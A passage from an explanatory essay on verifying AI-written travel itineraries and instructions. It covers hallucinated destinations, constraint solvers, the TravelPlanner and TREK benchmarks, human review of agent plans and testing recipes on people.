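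The mayor asked ChatGPT too. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) quotes the mayor as saying that it gave that weekend as the date, but Europa FM reports that it gave 4–5 September 2025, the dates of the previous year's festival. In June, however, the news agency Agerpres (2026) had reported that the village suspended the festival in 2025, so those dates may have been wrong for 2025 as well as 2026. To decide whether to make the trip, people needed an announcement about 2026.

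An AI-generated article on a tour company's website recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs" in the Australian state of Tasmania. The springs do not exist, and Weldborough has only a freezing river. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, quotes the owner of the local hotel, who was getting about five calls a day about the springs and two or three visitors looking for them.

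The company's owner normally reviews every article but was abroad when this one appeared. A review might not have helped, because the article listed the springs beside real ones (Saueurs, 2026, *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*) and the company is based in another state. A reviewer who only read the text would have had no reason to single out Weldborough.

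### Rules and facts in an itinerary

A program needs only the request and the plan to test some of the rules an itinerary has to satisfy. The total cost must be within the budget, the trip must cover the right dates, and the traveller can't be in two places at once.

Other preconditions are facts that somebody has to look up, such as whether a museum opens on Sundays. Saueurs describes two travellers who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up a mountain in Japan. It gave them the wrong operating hours for the ropeway down, and they were stuck at the top in the dark. The mountain and the ropeway were real, and checking the plan against rules about budgets or dates would not have revealed the mistake.

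The two kinds of check depend on each other. A program can add up the prices in a plan correctly, but the total will still be wrong if the prices are wrong.

### A weekend that doesn't fit together

In the invented trip below, suppose every place exists, every time is correct and the cost is within budget. The cave is an hour by bus from the town, and everything else is in the town.

| When | Plan | Facts looked up |
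|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 11:00 | Arrive by train | The museum is 15 minutes' walk from the station |
| Saturday, 11:15–13:15 | Visit the museum | Open Saturdays 10:00–17:00, closed Sundays |
| Saturday, 14:00–16:00 | Tour the cave | One tour a day, at 14:00 |
| Sunday, 10:00–13:00 | Take a boat trip | Runs every day |
| Sunday, 15:00 | Leave by train | The ticket is valid only on this train |

The traveller gets to the cave at 14:15 and misses the tour. Someone who checks the items one by one will find nothing wrong, and the 45 minutes between the museum and the cave seem like plenty of time to anyone who doesn't know how long the bus takes.

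Changing the order doesn't help. Let $m$ be the time on Saturday when the museum visit starts, in hours after midnight. The visit takes two hours, so the train's arrival and the museum's closing time require

$$11.25 \le m \le 15.$$

If the cave tour is also on Saturday, the traveller has to leave the museum at least an hour before it starts or reach the museum at least an hour after it ends:

$$m + 2 + 1 \le 14 \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge 14 + 2 + 1.$$

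The visit would have to start by 11:00 or no earlier than 17:00, and neither is possible. If the tour is on Sunday, the traveller gets back to town at 17:00, two hours after the train leaves. No plan can include everything on the list.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can do this reasoning automatically. It searches for values that meet a set of logical and numerical conditions, or proves that none exist. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), a language model breaks a travel request into steps and turns them into code for such a solver. If the solver finds no plan, the system works with the user to try to make the request feasible.

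Solvers can often identify the conflicting conditions, which makes the plan easier to repair. In the example, the conflict involves the two trains, the museum and the cave, so giving up the boat trip would not resolve it. The traveller could take a train that arrives by 10:45, leave the museum 15 minutes early, or pay for a train home at 17:00 or later and see the cave on Sunday. The solver can confirm that each change works, but only the traveller knows which would be least annoying.

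The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) reports that this approach performed much better than agents that rely on prompting alone. It also describes systems that correct faulty itineraries with fixed rules, and others that calculate the itinerary with integer programming, which finds the best combination of whole-number choices. All of them still depend on a correct translation of the request. If the language model leaves out the bus journey, the solver will accept the original plan.

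### From TravelPlanner to TREK

The first widely used test of AI travel planning, *TravelPlanner* (2024), contains 1,225 requests that vary in trip length and in how many conditions the traveller sets. An agent has to collect information with tools and write a multi-day plan. The plan must meet the traveller's conditions, such as a budget, as well as common-sense conditions. It must also fit limits set by the environment, such as a lack of flights on the chosen day.

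A plan passes only if it meets every condition. Early scores were very low, with an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo passing on 0.6% of requests.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on harder requests. Every trip in the benchmark needs flights, hotels, car hire and attractions, and a program scores the plans by fixed rules in nine categories. Of the 800 requests, 267 are impossible because of the route, the budget or something that doesn't exist. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6, wrote perfect plans for 46.2% of the other 533. The median agent did so for 6.6% and the worst for none, though stronger models have come out since.

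GPT-5.6 lost most of its marks on needs that the traveller hadn't stated. Many requests describe the traveller, for example as "with children" or "disabled traveler", and the benchmark lists the facilities that each kind of traveller requires. GPT-5.6 met these needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but it passed each of the other eight headings at least 86.7% of the time. A plan that fails only for this reason may be possible to carry out, but it could still be useless to somebody in a wheelchair.

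In 13.3% of its plans, even the best agent left the traveller too little time to get from one stop to the next, as with the museum and the cave. For the worst agent, the figure was 93.8%.

A fixed list of needs can cause false alarms, because a family might not mind going without something the benchmark requires. But the result suggests a useful way to divide the checking between travellers and programs. Travellers know their own needs best, so they can check the part that GPT-5.6 gets wrong most often, provided the plan mentions the relevant facilities. Programs can check the budget and travel times.

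TREK can't measure how well an agent copes with out-of-date information, such as a website that lists last year's festival. Qi and colleagues generated all 212,530 flights, hotels and other records so that the facts would always agree with one another. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) presents a benchmark with requests from real users and stored results from real travel tools. Storing the results makes the test repeatable but also means that nothing changes between the search and the trip.

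Real-world scores could therefore be worse. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher quoted by Ralphs, says that 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes, based on research she doesn't name. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which models wrote the itineraries and whether a mistake means a wrong ticket price or a path that doesn't exist.

### How people judge an agent's plan

In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, He and colleagues gave each participant six tasks and an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model. The agent's plan was correct for three tasks and faulty for the other three. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The tasks were simulated, so no real money was at stake.

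Before the plan ran, participants said whether they trusted it to give the right result. The table combines the answers of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans. The last two columns show how often the result was correct.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct when the agent ran alone | Correct when people could step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency orders | Faulty | 84% | 0% | 0% |
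| Credit card payment | Faulty | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| TV repair booking | Faulty | 94% | 44% | 42% |
| Weekday alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Return flights | Correct | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Week in Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 23% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the faulty plans and 87% of the correct ones. There were only three plans of each kind, so the exact match is a coincidence, but people's answers were almost no help in identifying the faulty plans. The faulty plans were also for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so one might have expected participants to be more careful with them.

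A reviewer who approves good and bad plans at the same rate does not filter out the bad ones. If 40% of the plans are good and the reviewer approves 87% of each kind, the share of good plans stays at 40% after the review. If the reviewer looked up some facts and approved only 20% of the bad plans, but still 87% of the good ones, 74% of the approved plans would be good.

A faulty plan didn't always lead to a wrong result, though. The credit card plan usually worked, so people who trusted it were often right about the outcome. The plan for the week in Japan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Whoever approves a plan is also trusting the agent to carry it out properly.

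The currency orders are the clearest case of a plausible but wrong plan. The plan put both orders into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second order every time. When people could edit the plan, the success rate rose only to between 10% and 13%, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit. One participant wrote of the plans in general, "I do not find any space for improvement".

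Seeing the result helped people more than reading the plan did. In the group that could not change anything, 89% trusted the currency plan before it ran, and 52% trusted the result afterwards, even though one of the two orders was missing.

Editing also made good plans worse. The plan for the alarms was correct, and the agent set them properly for 89–95% of the people who couldn't edit it but for only 75–82% of those who could. Stepping in while the agent worked helped more with the week in Japan, raising the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement consistently improved the results, and both made the work more tiring.

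People with their own money at stake would probably look more closely, and newer agents would make fewer of these mistakes. The fault in the currency plan was also specific to this agent, since a bank clerk who read the same step would have placed both orders.

### When approval adds information

A reviewer can catch a fault by knowing something the plan's author didn't. In Peru, a local guide overheard two tourists who were about to set off for a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" and stopped them, according to Saueurs. The guide knew that there was no such canyon. Similarly, the drivers who corrected Claude's route on Mars had seen pictures that Claude hadn't.

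Reviewers can also add information by working something out. Even someone who doesn't know the area can find the problem by looking up the bus to the cave and adding an hour to 13:15. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment could often check the robot plans this way, probably because they had practised with the rules and could follow each short plan in their heads.

Third, reviewers contribute their own wishes. For example, only the traveller can say whether two hours in the museum matter more than a cheap ticket home.

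Without any of these, a reviewer can only judge how well the plan reads. Asking for a reason or a source would make an approval more informative. Instead of "looks good", a reviewer might write "The town hall's website lists the festival for 5 September 2026", which somebody can check.

### VeriPlan: a model checker for everyday plans

*VeriPlan* (2025) describes a system that lets ordinary users check plans written by a language model. A rule translator turns the user's wishes into formal rules, and a flexibility adjuster lets the user decide how strict those rules are. A model checker, the kind of program that tested the plan for the coloured rings, then tests the plan against the rules.

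The rules concern time and order, and the translator relies on templates for them. A template for "A before B", for example, could turn "I want to see the museum before the cave" into

$$\lnot\,\text{cave}\ \ U\ \ \text{museum},$$

which means that the traveller doesn't visit the cave until after reaching the museum. Users don't have to write or read the formula. Templates also limit what the language model can get wrong, because it only has to choose the right one and fill in the blanks. However, a wish that fits no template can't become a rule in this way, and the researchers tested their templates on a limited set of situations.

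A checker should be flexible because people seldom mean all their wishes equally strictly. In the weekend example, the train home is fixed, but the length of the museum visit probably isn't. A checker that treats both as absolute will reject a plan with a visit of an hour and three quarters, which most travellers would accept.

With VeriPlan, people review their own rules as well as the finished plan. This makes better use of what they know, because it's easier to recognise whether a rule matches what they want than to notice that two times on different lines clash. But the model checker can't verify that the opening hours in the plan are right, and users may forget to mention a wish that seems obvious to them.

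The user study had 12 participants, which is enough to find out where users get confused but too few to measure how much the system helps. For example, if nine of 12 participants preferred a system, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who prefer it would run from about 43% to 95%.

### When people carry out the steps

People can often carry out plans that a validator would reject. A recipe that tells them to take the milk from the fridge doesn't have to tell them to open the door. If a museum is closed, they can visit another one. Many of the tourists in Jurilovca stayed and made the best of the trip, according to Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026).

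Plans for people can also have preconditions about the person, such as skill or equipment, so one person may be able to carry out a plan that another can't. The OECD's *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes two Lithuanian tourists who followed a route suggested by AI into climbing terrain, got stuck and had to be rescued by helicopter. The summary doesn't make clear whether the route was wrong or just too difficult for them. An experienced climber with a rope might have completed it.

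Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. "Knead until the dough is smooth" is clear to a baker, but a beginner may stop too early, thinking the dough is ready. More text doesn't always solve this, because the beginner needs to have felt properly kneaded dough once.

People also don't always notice when a step has failed. Someone who followed Llama 3.1 8B's instructions for making cake flour would end up with sifted all-purpose flour, which looks much the same as cake flour. They would notice a problem only after baking the cake, and might think the oven caused it.

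Feedback of this kind also affects whether people keep trusting AI. *AI hallucinations in tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) reports experiments on travel advice in which errors made people less willing to follow a recommendation, and even less willing when the errors had bad consequences. The experiments measured people's intentions rather than what they did on a trip. If the effect holds in practice, errors that nobody connects with the instructions will do little to make people more careful.

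People can use the same method as the robot monitor PLANEX and check early what the later steps need. The last step of the hikers' plan in Japan was to take the ropeway down after sunset. Nothing they did on the way up could make the ropeway run later, so its operating hours belonged to $K(1)$, the facts that had to hold before they set off. Checking the operator's timetable at the bottom would have taken a minute, but the information was of little use once they had reached the top.

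### Testing instructions on people

The scores that Chang and colleagues and Rahmani and colleagues report for how-to procedures come from people and language models that read the procedures. To find out whether a procedure works, somebody has to follow it, and the result depends heavily on who tests it.

As an invented example, suppose that a slow-cooker recipe leaves out the cooking time. Of the experienced cooks, 90% choose a suitable time themselves, but only 30% of beginners do. A test with experienced cooks would give the recipe a success rate of about 90%. If 80% of the people who use it are beginners, the real rate is

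$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 42\%.$$

Experienced cooks can fill gaps in a recipe without anyone noticing. Testers should therefore write down everything they had to add, guess or look up, so that missing steps can be identified even when the dish turns out well.

Someone other than the testers should judge the result, since the testers may not recognise a failure. It also helps to give a second group instructions written by a person. If half of the beginners fail with those too, the task may be hard to learn from text.

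Small tests of instructions also leave the failure rate uncertain. If 20 beginners follow a procedure and all succeed, the failure rate among similar beginners could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the rover. A rate that high may be acceptable for a stew recipe, but not for instructions on wiring a cooker.
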